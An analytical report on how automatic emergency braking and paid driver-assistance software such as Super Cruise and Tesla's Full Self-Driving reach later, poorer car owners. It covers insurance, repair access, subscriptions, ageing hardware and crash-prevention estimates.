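Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Closing Shop* that insurance prices have risen 122% since 2012, compared with 40% for overall consumer prices. They blame higher repair costs, which they attribute partly to carmakers' control of repair software. But premiums also cover injuries, lawsuits and theft, so the 122% rise does not measure the effect of repair costs alone.

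Insurers can give the full savings from driver assistance to owners of equipped cars only if they know which cars have it. An insurer without build records like the ones Mazda gave the Highway Loss Data Institute can price by a model's average claims, but then owners of unequipped cars share the savings. This matters most for cars from 2015 to 2022, when automatic emergency braking was often optional.

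### Owners with liability cover only

Most states require liability insurance, but owners can drop collision coverage once they have paid off the car loan. Dropping it often makes sense for an old car. If the car is worth $4,000 and the policy has a $500 deductible, the insurer will pay at most $3,500.

Without collision cover, an owner who causes a crash pays for all the damage to their own car. If another driver was at fault, that driver's liability insurance, if any, should pay. Comprehensive cover, which many of the same owners also drop, usually covers cracked windshields.

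The savings from AEB go mainly to the owner's insurer and to other drivers, while the owner pays to keep it working. Suppose a liability-only policy costs $900 a year, of which $650 pays for claims, half for property damage and half for injuries. Mazda's basic AEB cut payouts for damage to other people's property by 10% and the number of injury claims against drivers by 9%. If injury payouts fell by the same percentage as injury claims, and the insurer passed on all the savings, the owner would save about $60 a year.

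If a windshield is replaced once every 20 years, the $360 camera calibration averages $18 a year. The owner comes out ahead on average, before counting any crash damage. But the premium savings, if there are any, come at $5 a month, while the $360 is due all at once. An owner who skips the calibration pays the same premium, because the insurer doesn't know about it. Skipping it also reduces protection for other people on the road, who have no say in the decision.

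### Access to calibration tools

Independent repair shops matter most to owners of older cars, whose warranties have expired. How much these owners save by avoiding dealers is uncertain. Wiens and colleagues cite a 2020 Massachusetts study in which dealers charged 36% more than independents for the same work, but AAA found similar hourly rates at dealers and independents in Michigan.

Most of the independent shops that Wiens and colleagues surveyed lacked the brand-specific equipment needed to calibrate driver-assistance sensors. In the previous year, 88% of the mechanics had turned away a repair because they lacked software tools. Customers they turn away may have no practical alternative if the nearest dealer is far away, and more than a million Americans live over 100 miles from a Nissan dealer. Some carmakers also use software to tie a part to one car. This can stop a shop from fitting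 a working radar from a scrapyard, which is often the only affordable option for an old car.

Wiens and colleagues estimate that buying, downloading and logging in to manufacturers' software wastes about $12 billion of mechanics' time a year, or roughly $41 for each vehicle in the fleet. Wiens works for iFixit, which sells repair parts and tools, and his co-authors' organizations campaign for the right to repair. *Small businesses need the Right to Repair*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that 63% of independent shops struggle to get data for routine repairs. Roland Berger's *Repair Rights at a Crossroads*, commissioned by parts suppliers, projects that restrictions will cost consumers an extra $34 billion a year by 2035 if no new law passes. All these figures come from groups that would benefit from new laws.

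The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, reached a milder conclusion in 2024. It found that independent shops generally had the information and tools they needed under an agreement carmakers signed in 2014, though some still faced limits. It based this partly on interviews and on complaints that may not be typical, so it could not say how common those limits were.

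Better access to data would solve only part of the calibration problem. IIHS points out that some calibrations need a large indoor space, special training and expensive equipment, and that the procedures differ between carmakers and change often. Windshield installers who work in customers' driveways can't easily set up a static calibration there. IIHS recommends simpler, standardized procedures and an affordable central database of instructions for all makes.

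### Safety, security and the right to repair

Carmakers argue that limits on repair access protect their intellectual property and keep products safe, and they warn that hackers could exploit open access to a car's computers. The security argument is strongest for remote connections, through which one attacker might reach thousands of cars. In June 2023 federal safety regulators told carmakers not to comply with a Massachusetts law requiring open remote access, because hackers might take control of steering or brakes. Two months later, the regulators accepted a version of open access that works only at short range.

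Calibrating a camera usually requires a cable and a car parked in the shop, so the danger of remote attacks is a weak reason to restrict it. Some newer cars have a security gateway that blocks outside tools from sending commands until the mechanic registers and logs in. Wiens and colleagues want carmakers to stop requiring registration and login for regular repairs, and to charge no more than $100 a month or $1,000 a year for software. A gateway gives some protection against a criminal with physical access to the car. Free registration for legitimate shops would keep that protection and lower repairers' costs.

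Carmakers also have a reasonable safety concern about calibration itself, because a careless shop can leave AEB sensors aimed in the wrong direction. Restricting access may improve the repair if the owner goes to a well-equipped dealer instead. But an owner who can't afford the dealer may get no calibration at all, in which case the restriction makes the car less safe.

### The law in the United States and Europe

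Thirteen American states had right-to-repair laws in July 2026, but only those in Massachusetts and Maine covered cars, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). For cars from model year 2002 onward, both laws require carmakers to give access to diagnostic systems on fair and reasonable terms. A carmakers' association has fought the Massachusetts rules on remote data in court since 2020. A federal judge dismissed its remaining claims in February 2025, and the association's appeal was still pending in July 2026.

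Maine passed a follow-up law in April 2026 that created a commission to monitor compliance. Elsewhere, independent shops rely mainly on the voluntary agreement of 2014.

In May 2026 a House committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes a reduced version of the REPAIR Act. This version would turn the industry's voluntary agreements into law and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Shops could then make carmakers keep their promises, but would gain little access beyond what carmakers have already promised. The White House also announced a plan to make car repairs easier, but right-to-repair campaigners considered it insufficient (Carscoops, *The White House Wants To Make It Easier To Fix Your Own*, 2026). In September, Stratmann was still urging Congress to pass a vehicle repair law before a December 11 deadline (*Trump backs the freedom to fix. Now Congress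 must act*, 2026).

European Union law requires carmakers to give independent repairers access to repair information for a reasonable fee. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Fiat Chrysler's Italian subsidiary could not make shops register and connect through its own server before using the diagnostic port. A repair chain and the windshield company Carglass had brought the case.

Europe also inspects cars more regularly than the United States does. EU countries must test a car within four years of its first registration and at least every two years after that. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed yearly tests for cars more than ten years old and new checks on electronic safety systems, including driver assistance. A minority of American states require regular safety inspections, which mostly cover items such as brakes, lights and tires. Texas stopped requiring them for private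 cars in 2025.

Inspections could find broken systems that owners have learned to ignore. A scan for fault codes takes only minutes, but it would miss a badly aimed sensor that has set no code, and a full check of the aim would take much longer and cost more. Failing cars for these faults could also hurt the owners that inspections are meant to protect. The owner of a 14-year-old car with a broken radar might have to pay more than $1,000 to repair it or switch to an even older car that passes because it never had AEB. Inspectors could instead report the fault without failing the car, which would at least tell the owner and the next buyer what needed fixing.

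## Paid software, ageing hardware and what later owners receive

An airbag works no matter who owns the car, and so does automatic emergency braking (AEB) if its camera is aimed correctly. Besides working sensors, some systems that steer continuously require a subscription, a licence that transfers when the car is sold, a mobile data connection, current maps or a computer fast enough for new software. A third owner may lack any of these.

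Ordinary lane centering avoids most of these problems because it only has to follow the painted lines, using the car's own camera. The extra conditions apply mainly to more capable level 2 systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, Tesla's system requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

### Super Cruise after the third year

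Super Cruise allows hands-free driving only on roads that GM has mapped with lidar, a laser scanner. OnStar, GM's connected-services business, puts the total at more than 600,000 miles in its *Super Cruise* FAQ. The car compares the map with its satellite position and with the lane lines its camera detects. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by 10 feet or more, nearly the width of a lane, so the car also receives corrections in real time. According to OnStar's Canadian site, the paid plan maintains the data connection for precise positioning and map updates.

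A new car with Super Cruise comes with three years of the service. After that, OnStar charges $39.99 a month or $399 a year. The monthly price has risen 60% since 2020, when The Drive reported it as $25. SlashGear's *Cadillac Confirms Super Cruise Subscription Price* says that owners who didn't pay would lose hands-free driving but keep adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. On some newer vehicles, the paid plan also includes Hands-On Steering Assist, GM's name for ordinary lane centering. Later owners of those vehicles may have to pay for a feature that comes with many other cars.

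The included period is over or nearly over by the time most cars are first resold. Someone who buys a car before then may still have trouble claiming the rest of a prepaid plan. In *Is the three year premium on the sticker transferable?*, a thread on OnStar's customer forum, a second owner complains of being refused a three-year plan listed on the car's original price sticker. The owner says OnStar's website promised that such plans would transfer. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that used-car buyers should confirm that a plan will transfer before they pay for the car.

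Most customers do not renew when the three years end. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told investors in January that the renewal rate was in the "low 40% range" (George, 2026, *How General Motors Is Turning Software And Subscriptions Into A Money Machine*). George attributes this rate to buyers of pre-owned cars, but GM has since given 30 to 40% as its general renewal rate, so the January figure probably covers first owners too. If 35% of owners renew, then after the third year the number of cars with Super Cruise installed will be nearly three times the number that can drive hands-free. The renewal rate is probably even lower among owners of ten-year-old cars, who tend to have less money.

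Carscoops' *GM Keeps 70 Cents Of Every Subscription Dollar* (2026) reports that GM expects 850,000 subscribers by the end of 2026. That total probably includes owners in their first three years, because GM treats part of the car's price as prepayment for the service, so it is a poor measure of how many people choose to pay.

A subscription also adds a way for the system to fail. In a service bulletin published by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, GM told dealers that some recent vehicles intermittently showed a "Super Cruise Subscription Required" message even though the owner had an active plan. The fault usually cleared after the driver restarted the car two or three times. GM was still looking for the cause.

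### Who owns Tesla's driving software

Tesla used to sell Full Self-Driving as a one-time purchase, most recently for $8,000. An owner who sold the car privately could pass the package on to the buyer, which raised the resale value. Since February 14, 2026, Tesla has offered it only by subscription, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Reportedly Says If You Buy FSD, You Can't Sell It*. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* page lists the U.S. price as $99 a month.

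It is less clear whether packages bought before then pass to a car's next owner. Shortly before the change, Tesla told customers in a marketing email that a purchased package "stays as long as you own it", which suggests that it ends when the car is sold. But Tesla said in the terms of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program* that a package moved to a new Tesla would stay with that car and be available to its next owner. Those terms cover only packages transferred to cars delivered by March 31, 2026. Anyone paying extra for a used Tesla with the software would therefore be safer with written confirmation that it will remain.

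The transfers also left some used cars with fewer features than their first owners had bought. A car whose package was transferred kept only basic Autopilot features, according to Tesla's *Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfers*. Its original sales papers could still list the package.

Newer Teslas may come with even less driver assistance. Basic Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering, and for years Tesla included it in the price of the car. George reports that Tesla recently ended its Autopilot features, apparently to push customers toward the subscription. If this policy continues, someone who buys a ten-year-old Tesla in 2036 could get fewer features without paying a monthly fee than someone who buys one in 2032.

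The change also moves much of the cost to later owners. Suppose the $8,000 package lost value at the same rate as the average new car, which might be worth a fifth of its original price after ten years. A third owner buying the car at that age would pay about $1,600 extra for the package. A subscription at $99 a month would exceed $1,600 after 17 months. If the car's owners subscribed throughout a 20-year life, they would pay nearly $24,000 in total, about three times the old purchase price.

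Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* reports Tesla's claim that 75% of its new vehicles delivered in North America in the third quarter came with Full Self-Driving software, up from 55% in the second. These figures are weak evidence of demand among used-car buyers, who have less to spend. Used-car buyers also don't get the same 30-day free trial, which Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Trial for New Owners* limits to people who take delivery directly from the company.

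Tesla goes further with the Cybercab, its driverless car. In November it invited a limited group of customers to buy one for personal use. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) reports that the car will not move without a $299 monthly subscription. Five years of payments would come to $17,940, or 60% of the $29,990 purchase price given in EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026). Tesla can also change where the owner may use the car. The resale value of a ten-year-old Cybercab would therefore depend heavily on what Tesla charged by then and where it still allowed the car to operate.

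### Old computers and new software

A subscription is worth less if the car's computer cannot run the current software. Tesla put a computer called Hardware 3 in its cars from 2019 until 2023, when it began switching to Hardware 4. Hardware 3 has only about 15% of its successor's memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026), a Chinese news report. A driving system's neural network processes new camera images many times a second, and each time the computer must read the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Hardware 3 can read far fewer parameters in the same time, so its network has to be much smaller.

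For nearly two years, Hardware 3 cars lagged behind as Tesla released more capable software for newer Hardware 4 cars. In June 2026 the company began testing version 14 Lite, a reduced release for the older computer. Tesla describes it in the release notes as "distilled" from the full version. In distillation, engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, which usually works better than training the small network from scratch. The small network still has less capacity and may do worse in unusual situations.

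Model 3 and Model Y owners received version 14 Lite first. It reached older Model S and Model X cars with Intel processors in October, according to *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X* (Schock, 2026). The version for these older cars brought smoother driving and a choice of speed profiles, but it could not reverse, start from a parked position or let the driver choose where to park on arrival.

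Version 14 Lite is probably the last major upgrade for Teslas with Hardware 3, which Tesla has confirmed will not support driving without supervision. The Chinese car blogger 大船说车 (2026) reports in *400万特斯拉车主狂欢！FSD V14深夜上车，该有的技能都有了* that Version 15 will run only on Hardware 4 and the coming Hardware 5. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that on its October earnings call, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year but skipped a popular shareholder question about Hardware 3 upgrades.

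Hardware 3 cars are now about three to seven years old, so many are reaching their second owners. Tesla's American subscription page lists a single price, so the buyer of a used 2022 Model 3 would pay the same $99 a month as the owner of a new car with the full version. Some even older cars need a new computer before their owners can subscribe. Tesla charged $1,500 for one in 2021, according to Engadget's *Tesla offers a Full Self-Driving subscription for $199 per month*.

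### Five years of fees on a ten-year-old car

The three-year-old cars in Edmunds' data sold for an average of $32,039, and the 13-year-old sedan in the earlier example was worth $6,400. If value falls steadily between those ages, by about 15% a year, a ten-year-old car is worth roughly $10,000. The table also shows a cheaper and a more expensive car, because models with these systems tend to be expensive when new.

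| Subscription | Cost over five years | Share of an $8,000 car | Share of a $10,000 car | Share of a $15,000 car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise, paid yearly | $1,995 | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Super Cruise, paid monthly | $2,399 | 30% | 24% | 16% |
| Tesla's supervised driving | $5,940 | 74% | 59% | 40% |

These figures assume prices stay the same, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said the company's subscription fee will rise as the software improves. The subscription now costs $1,188 a year, more than the $900 liability policy in the earlier insurance example. A household that has dropped collision cover to save money is unlikely to spend more on driver assistance than on insurance.

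Owners who subscribe only for long trips could pay much less. Two months of Super Cruise a year would cost about $400 over five years, or 4% of the value of a $10,000 car. Few ten-year-old cars will have either system soon, since only about 5% of American vehicles had even ordinary lane centering with adaptive cruise control in 2023. The oldest cars with Super Cruise are Cadillac CT6 sedans from model year 2018.

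### When networks close and support ends

Cars often outlast the mobile networks they connect to. OnStar cut off cars with analog-only equipment at the start of 2008, as American carriers prepared to close their analog networks. More cars lost service in 2022, when AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon shut down 3G. Some carmakers supplied software updates or new modems, but others ended services on affected models, including some less than five years old. Many owners lost remote locking and live traffic information. Some also lost automatic crash notification, which calls for help and sends the car's location after a serious crash.

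Automatic emergency braking and airbags kept working after the 3G shutdown because they don't need a network. Super Cruise would stop working if its network closed, since it depends on a data connection. American carriers began offering 4G around 2010. If it lasts about 20 years, as 3G did, they will close it around 2030, when a 2020 model is ten years old. A car with only a 4G modem would then need new hardware to keep any connected feature.

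Carmakers promise to keep features running for much less than the 18 to 22 years that a typical American car lasts. According to its Canadian site, OnStar offers core features, including automatic crash response, for up to eight years on vehicles from 2025 onward. Someone who buys one of those vehicles when it is ten years old will get it after that period has ended. OnStar's American terms for Super Cruise do not specify how many years GM will keep the service running, and Tesla reserves the right to change the price and availability of its features.

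GM still lists the 2018 to 2020 CT6 as compatible with Super Cruise, so it has supported the earliest cars for about eight years. SlashGear estimated that fewer than 9,000 CT6s had the system. If 35% of their owners paid the full monthly price, GM would collect about $1.5 million a year. That would leave little money for a new modem or major software work, though the maps cost GM almost nothing extra because newer cars use them too.

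Support can also end when a carmaker fails. After Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, owners of its Ocean SUV set up an association to help keep the cars' software and services running. A used-car buyer has little way to judge whether a new carmaker will still exist in ten years.

Connected features are especially unlikely to work after a car is exported. GM's maps cover roads in the United States and Canada, so a car with Super Cruise could not use it for hands-free driving in West Africa. Its AEB could still work if the sensors were in good condition.

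### How updates and monthly fees can help later owners

Software updates have improved some cars long after their sale. Tesla's Version 14 Lite gave cars up to seven years old better supervised driving than they had when new. Super Cruise cars with an active plan also gain newly mapped roads at no extra charge, according to GM's *Super Cruise 101*. Once support ended, an old car would keep its existing software, as most cars always have.

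A monthly subscription can also let a later owner add a feature the first buyer declined, which is not possible with optional AEB. A later owner of a Tesla can subscribe even if nobody bought the package when the car was new, provided the car has the right computer. Under Tesla's Australian terms, for example, the car needs Hardware 3 or 4 and at least basic Autopilot. The owner can try the system for a month and cancel, without borrowing $8,000. Super Cruise helps later owners less in this way because it works only on cars built with the necessary equipment.

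Tesla charged most subscribers $199 a month in 2021, twice the current price, while the Super Cruise fee has gone up. Carmakers have a reason to keep older cars connected. GM keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of software and service revenue, according to Carscoops, and subscriptions from used-car buyers bring in money it would not otherwise get. A lower price for old cars could therefore be profitable, but neither OnStar nor Tesla advertises one in its standard American terms.

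Losing a subscription is not equivalent to losing AEB, because a lapsed plan takes away mostly comfort and convenience. It would also reduce safety if supervised automation itself prevents crashes, but that is much harder to show than the benefit of emergency braking.

### Cheap new cars in China

In China, a household with a modest income may be able to buy a new car with driving automation. In February 2025 the carmaker BYD announced that it would put its God's Eye driver-assistance system in most of its models without raising their prices. These included the Seagull, a small electric car that then started at 69,800 yuan. The basic version of God's Eye uses 12 cameras and five radars but no lidar, and BYD designed it to steer and control speed on highways while the driver supervises.

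BYD launched a larger, second-generation Seagull on October 20, 2026, priced at 65,900 to 99,900 yuan (Sia, 2026, *BYD's Second-Generation Seagull Hits Market in China*). The previous version started at about $10,000, a fifth of the average price of a new American vehicle (Johnson, 2026, *BYD is overhauling its cheapest EV, and it's bigger than expected*). Sia lists AEB among the new car's safety features but does not mention God's Eye, so buyers would need to check which of the five versions, if any, can steer continuously.

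The low price makes cheaper sensors and computers a plausible explanation but does not prove it, because large production volumes, lower wages and fierce competition also hold down the price of Chinese cars. Buyers' expectations matter too. The trade outlet Gasgoo reports in *A0-segment pure EV market, upheaval?* (2026) that many buyers of small electric cars in China will now pay more for space and better features.

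Unlike Tesla in its current offer, BYD included its God's Eye system in the car's price. Someone who buys a used Seagull with the system could therefore use it without a monthly fee, as long as BYD keeps to that policy and the software needs no paid service. The first cars sold under the 2025 policy are less than two years old, so nobody yet knows how well the system will work for a third owner.

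American households cannot take this route because the United States imposes tariffs of more than 100% on Chinese electric cars and bars Chinese software for connected cars from model year 2027. The nearest American equivalent is GM's small electric Bolt, which is available with Super Cruise for model year 2027. Its first buyers will get the three included years of Super Cruise, but a household that buys one used in 2037 will need a paid plan, if GM still offers one for the car.

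## How many crashes partial adoption prevents, and for whom

The longer a feature takes to spread through the fleet, the more crashes happen that it could have prevented. How many it prevents in the meantime depends on how well it works and on how many crashes the equipped cars would otherwise have had:

crashes prevented = relevant crashes × effectiveness × equipped cars' share of relevant crashes

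Relevant crashes are those the system is meant to prevent. Effectiveness is the percentage of these crashes that the system prevents in cars that have it. The first and last terms count the crashes that would have happened if no car had the system.

Suppose half the fleet has a system that halves the relevant crashes. People drive newer cars more, so the equipped half might cover 60% of all miles. If all drivers crash equally often per mile, the equipped cars would have had 60% of the crashes without the system. It prevents half of those, or 30% of the total. If drivers of the other cars instead crash 1.5 times as often per mile, their 40% of the miles produces as many crashes as the equipped cars' 60% would have without the system (40 × 1.5 = 60). The equipped cars would then have had half the crashes, so the system prevents 25% of the total.

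More generally, if equipped cars drive a share m of all miles and drivers of other cars crash r times as often per mile, the equipped cars' share of crashes is m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × r). In this example, that equals their share of the fleet because the differences in mileage and crash rate cancel out, but they won't always. Teenagers, for instance, tend to drive older cars and have nearly four times the crash rate per mile of drivers aged 20 and over, according to *Vehicle Age and Driver Assistance Technologies in Fatal Crashes*.

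### How well AEB works

The best estimates come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the federal road-safety agency NHTSA. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the partnership, matched nine carmakers' factory records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The resulting paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced front-to-rear crashes, in which a car hits the one ahead, by 49%.

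Police reports don't include a car's mileage, so PARTS measured how much each group of cars was on the road by counting how often other drivers hit them from behind. For example, cars with pedestrian AEB had 4,168 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, and other drivers hit these cars from behind 290,485 times. That is 14.3 such injury crashes for every 1,000 hits from behind, 26% lower than the 19.5 for cars without the system.

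The equipped cars were also newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. After PARTS adjusted for model year, driver, road, weather and other factors, the reduction was only 9%. A simple comparison of cars with and without a feature can therefore make the feature look nearly three times as effective as it is.

The method would still exaggerate the benefit if AEB made cars brake so suddenly that other drivers hit them from behind more often. To check for such problems, NHTSA's *PARTS* used the actual mileage of individual vehicles in two market segments and found a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% from the usual method. Any such bias is therefore probably small.

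AEB also prevents injuries. In PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%, and those with fatal or serious injuries by 42%. The reduction may be smaller for the worst crashes because these more often involve high speeds and drunk drivers, which AEB handles less well.

Older versions of automatic emergency braking (AEB) work almost as well as newer ones. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. Someone who buys a 2016 car with AEB therefore gets nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of the newer systems, as long as the car's AEB still works. The oldest cars in the data were about eight years old when they crashed, so these figures don't show how well AEB works at 12 or 15 years.

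PARTS had data on whether the factory had installed AEB, but not on whether it was on or working at the time of the crash. The 49% is therefore an average that includes cars whose AEB was off or broken, so it belongs in the formula with the share of cars that have AEB installed. Using the smaller share whose AEB is on and working would count the systems that were off or broken twice.

Carmakers have an interest in favorable results and could block a PARTS study, because PARTS makes decisions by consensus. Insurance data provide a check. In the Mazda study described earlier, HLDI found that basic AEB reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13%. This is consistent with PARTS's result, because such claims come from many kinds of crash. If front-to-rear crashes caused 30% of these claims, halving those crashes would reduce the claims by 15%.

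HLDI also found that blind spot detection, combined with a warning of cross traffic when reversing, reduced claims for injuries to other people by 13% but claims for damage to the driver's own car by only 4%.

AEB's effectiveness varies by vehicle and may also vary with road conditions and driver age. PARTS found that it was about 4% higher for every 1,000-pound reduction in vehicle weight, and lower in full-size pickups. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with AEB made up an unexpectedly large share of front-to-rear crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. The 2026 study did not measure effectiveness directly, so it shows where AEB may need improvement but cannot show how much worse it performs there.

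With AEB on a little over 40% of vehicles at the end of 2026, the formula implies that it now prevents about 20% of front-to-rear crashes. This assumes that, without AEB, equipped cars would crash as often as other cars. On the same assumption, AEB would prevent about 27% in 2029, when HLDI expects it on 55% of vehicles, and 47% in 2045.

### Pedestrians at night

Pedestrian crashes are much harder for AEB to prevent, since a person can step into the road with little warning and is difficult to see in the dark. In its injury study, PARTS estimated that pedestrian AEB reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%, and fatal or serious ones by 10%. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 17.8%.

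Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimated a larger reduction in pedestrian crash risk, about 27%, in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). But she found no evidence that the systems worked in the dark on unlit roads, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. PARTS's overall figure is based on many more crashes, so it is probably a better estimate of the average effect.

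Most pedestrian deaths happen in darkness and on relatively fast roads (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023, *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies*). If Cicchino is right, the systems are least effective in those conditions. PARTS found no difference by lighting, even for cars with automatic high beams, but considered its sample too small to detect one, so its results don't contradict hers.

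About 21% of vehicles had pedestrian automatic emergency braking in 2023. If the system prevents 8.5% of the crashes in which an equipped car would injure a pedestrian or cyclist, it would have prevented less than 2% of all such crashes that year. Equipping every car would raise that to only 8.5%. Pedestrians therefore have more to gain from better systems than from faster adoption of current ones.

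### Lane keeping and supervised automation

Systems that steer have smaller measured benefits than AEB. PARTS compared crashes in which a single car left the road. Lane departure warning alone made no measurable difference. Cars that also had lane keeping had 5% fewer of these crashes and 9% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. For cars that had lane centering as well, the reductions were 4% and 11%. The differences between these two groups are too small to show that lane centering adds anything to lane keeping.

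In a separate study, NHTSA estimated that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in fatal crashes of this kind. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be close to zero or much larger than PARTS found. Many drivers switch lane keeping off, which lowers the average benefit in both studies.

The next table compares PARTS's results for the three kinds of crash.

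| System | Crashes it should prevent | Crashes in the data | Fatal or serious | Reduction in all | Reduction in fatal or serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the car ahead | 583,000 | 5,700 | 49% | 42% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting someone outside a vehicle | 17,000* | 5,500 | 9%* | 10% |
| Lane keeping with lane centering | Leaving the road | 193,000 | over 7,500 | 4% | 12% |

\* *Injury crashes only.*

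Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works best against front-to-rear crashes, which are common but rarely cause serious harm. About 1% of these crashes were fatal or serious, compared with nearly a third of the injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. AEB will therefore reduce the number of crashes much more than the number of deaths.

None of these figures measures the effect of supervised automation (adaptive cruise control combined with lane centering). PARTS counted cars that had lane centering, whether or not it was on, and Work Truck, a trade magazine, reports that drivers use such systems only occasionally. According to Automotive Fleet's *Recent Study Questions Safety of Partial Automation in Vehicles* (2024), research by IIHS and HLDI found that these systems did not improve safety.

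Any benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose drivers use such a system for 10% of their miles, and it halves their crashes during those miles. It then prevents at most 5% of their crashes, and probably fewer, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. The same cars usually have AEB too, and its much larger effect would be hard to separate from the system's.

Supervised automation could also make driving more dangerous if drivers stop paying attention. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to compare similar drivers on similar roads with the system on and off. Comparing crashes per mile would make the system look safer than it is, because drivers turn it on mainly where driving is easy. For now, there is strong evidence that lower-income households lose protection by waiting for automatic emergency braking, but little evidence that they lose any by waiting for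 supervised automation.

### Old cars in fatal crashes

In *Vehicle Age and Driver Assistance Technologies in Fatal Crashes*, Fangda Zhang and colleagues examined 81,145 drivers in fatal crashes between 2016 and 2021. The drivers were aged 15 to 18 or 31 to 55, and 41% of them died. The risk of death was 1.19 times as high for drivers of cars 6 to 15 years old as for drivers of cars up to five years old, and 1.31 times as high for drivers of cars over 15 years old.

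These figures are adjusted for the driver's age and sex, seat belt use and the year of the crash. Before adjustment, the risk in the oldest cars was 1.88 times as high, so much of the raw difference came from who was driving and whether they wore a seat belt. Belted drivers had a 63% lower risk of death than unbelted ones, a far larger difference than that between old and new cars.

The researchers also had records of driver-assistance equipment for 3,979 of the newer vehicles. They gave each vehicle one point for each of four kinds of technology it had: adaptive cruise control, frontal crash prevention, lane and side assistance, and lighting. Each additional kind was associated with a 6% lower risk of death. If the effects multiply, a driver with all four would have a 22% lower risk than one with none. But cars with more technology tend to be more expensive and are often larger, so they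 may protect their drivers better for other reasons.

The database contains only crashes in which somebody died, so it omits crashes that AEB prevented or made survivable for everyone involved. The study therefore estimates a driver's risk of dying once a fatal crash has happened, which can be very different from the overall risk of dying on the road.

The share of fatal crashes that kill the driver can be a misleading measure of how a system affects drivers. Suppose cars without pedestrian AEB are in 100 fatal crashes, of which 60 kill a pedestrian and 40 kill the driver. An identical group of cars has pedestrian AEB, which prevents 30 of the pedestrian deaths. That group is in 70 fatal crashes, and 40 of them kill the driver. The driver's share rises from 40% in the first group to 57% in the second, so the system would look dangerous to drivers even though the same number of them died in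 both groups.

The effect of age also includes much besides driver assistance. Car structures and airbags have improved over the years, so a 2003 sedan protects people less in a crash than a 2019 one, even if neither has AEB. Rust and worn parts may add to the difference. The figure of 1.31 is therefore evidence that poorer households' older cars protect them less, but it doesn't show how much of that disadvantage AEB would remove.

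### Who is protected

When AEB prevents a front-to-rear crash, people in both cars benefit. The driver behind also avoids the repair bill and probably a higher premium, while the driver ahead avoids a crash they could have done little to prevent. People outside cars benefit only from AEB in other people's vehicles.

HLDI's Mazda data suggest that much of AEB's benefit goes to people outside the car that has it. Basic AEB reduced claims for injuries to those people by 9%, but HLDI found no statistically significant reduction in claims under the two kinds of insurance that cover the car's occupants. One reason is that those two kinds also pay when another driver causes the crash, which AEB in the insured car usually can't prevent.

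This spillover makes the gap in protection smaller than the gap in ownership. In the earlier illustration for 2026, 50% of higher-income households' cars had AEB, as did 33% of lower-income households' cars. Suppose that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes and that, without it, every driver would be equally likely to hit the car ahead and to be hit from behind.

| Front-to-rear crashes prevented | Higher-income drivers | Lower-income drivers |
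|---|---|---|
| Driver's car would have hit another | 25% | 17% |
| Another car would have hit the driver's | 21% | 21% |
| Both together | 23% | 19% |

AEB ownership differs by 17 percentage points between the two groups, but the share of crashes prevented differs by only about 4 points. Lower-income drivers get more than half of their protection from AEB in other people's cars.

The two groups' figures in the second row are equal only if both groups meet the same mix of cars. If each group met only cars from households like its own, AEB would prevent 17% of crashes in both rows for lower-income drivers and 25% for higher-income drivers, doubling the gap to about 8 points. Real traffic falls between even mixing and complete separation, because people from different neighborhoods share highways but make many of their shorter trips close to home.

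### When both cars need the equipment

AEB works whether or not the car ahead has it, so each additional equipped car adds about the same benefit. Some other systems, such as vehicle-to-vehicle communication, work only if both cars have them. Cars with this system send each other their position and speed by radio, which can warn a driver about a car approaching from behind a building.

If half of all cars have such a system and cars meet at random, both cars in a pair will have it 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Equipment in either car could prevent some other crashes. For instance, when two drivers change into the same lane from opposite sides, a blind spot warning in one car may be enough.

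| Cars with the system | Car behind has it (AEB) | Both cars have it | At least one has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 56% | 94% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | over 99% |

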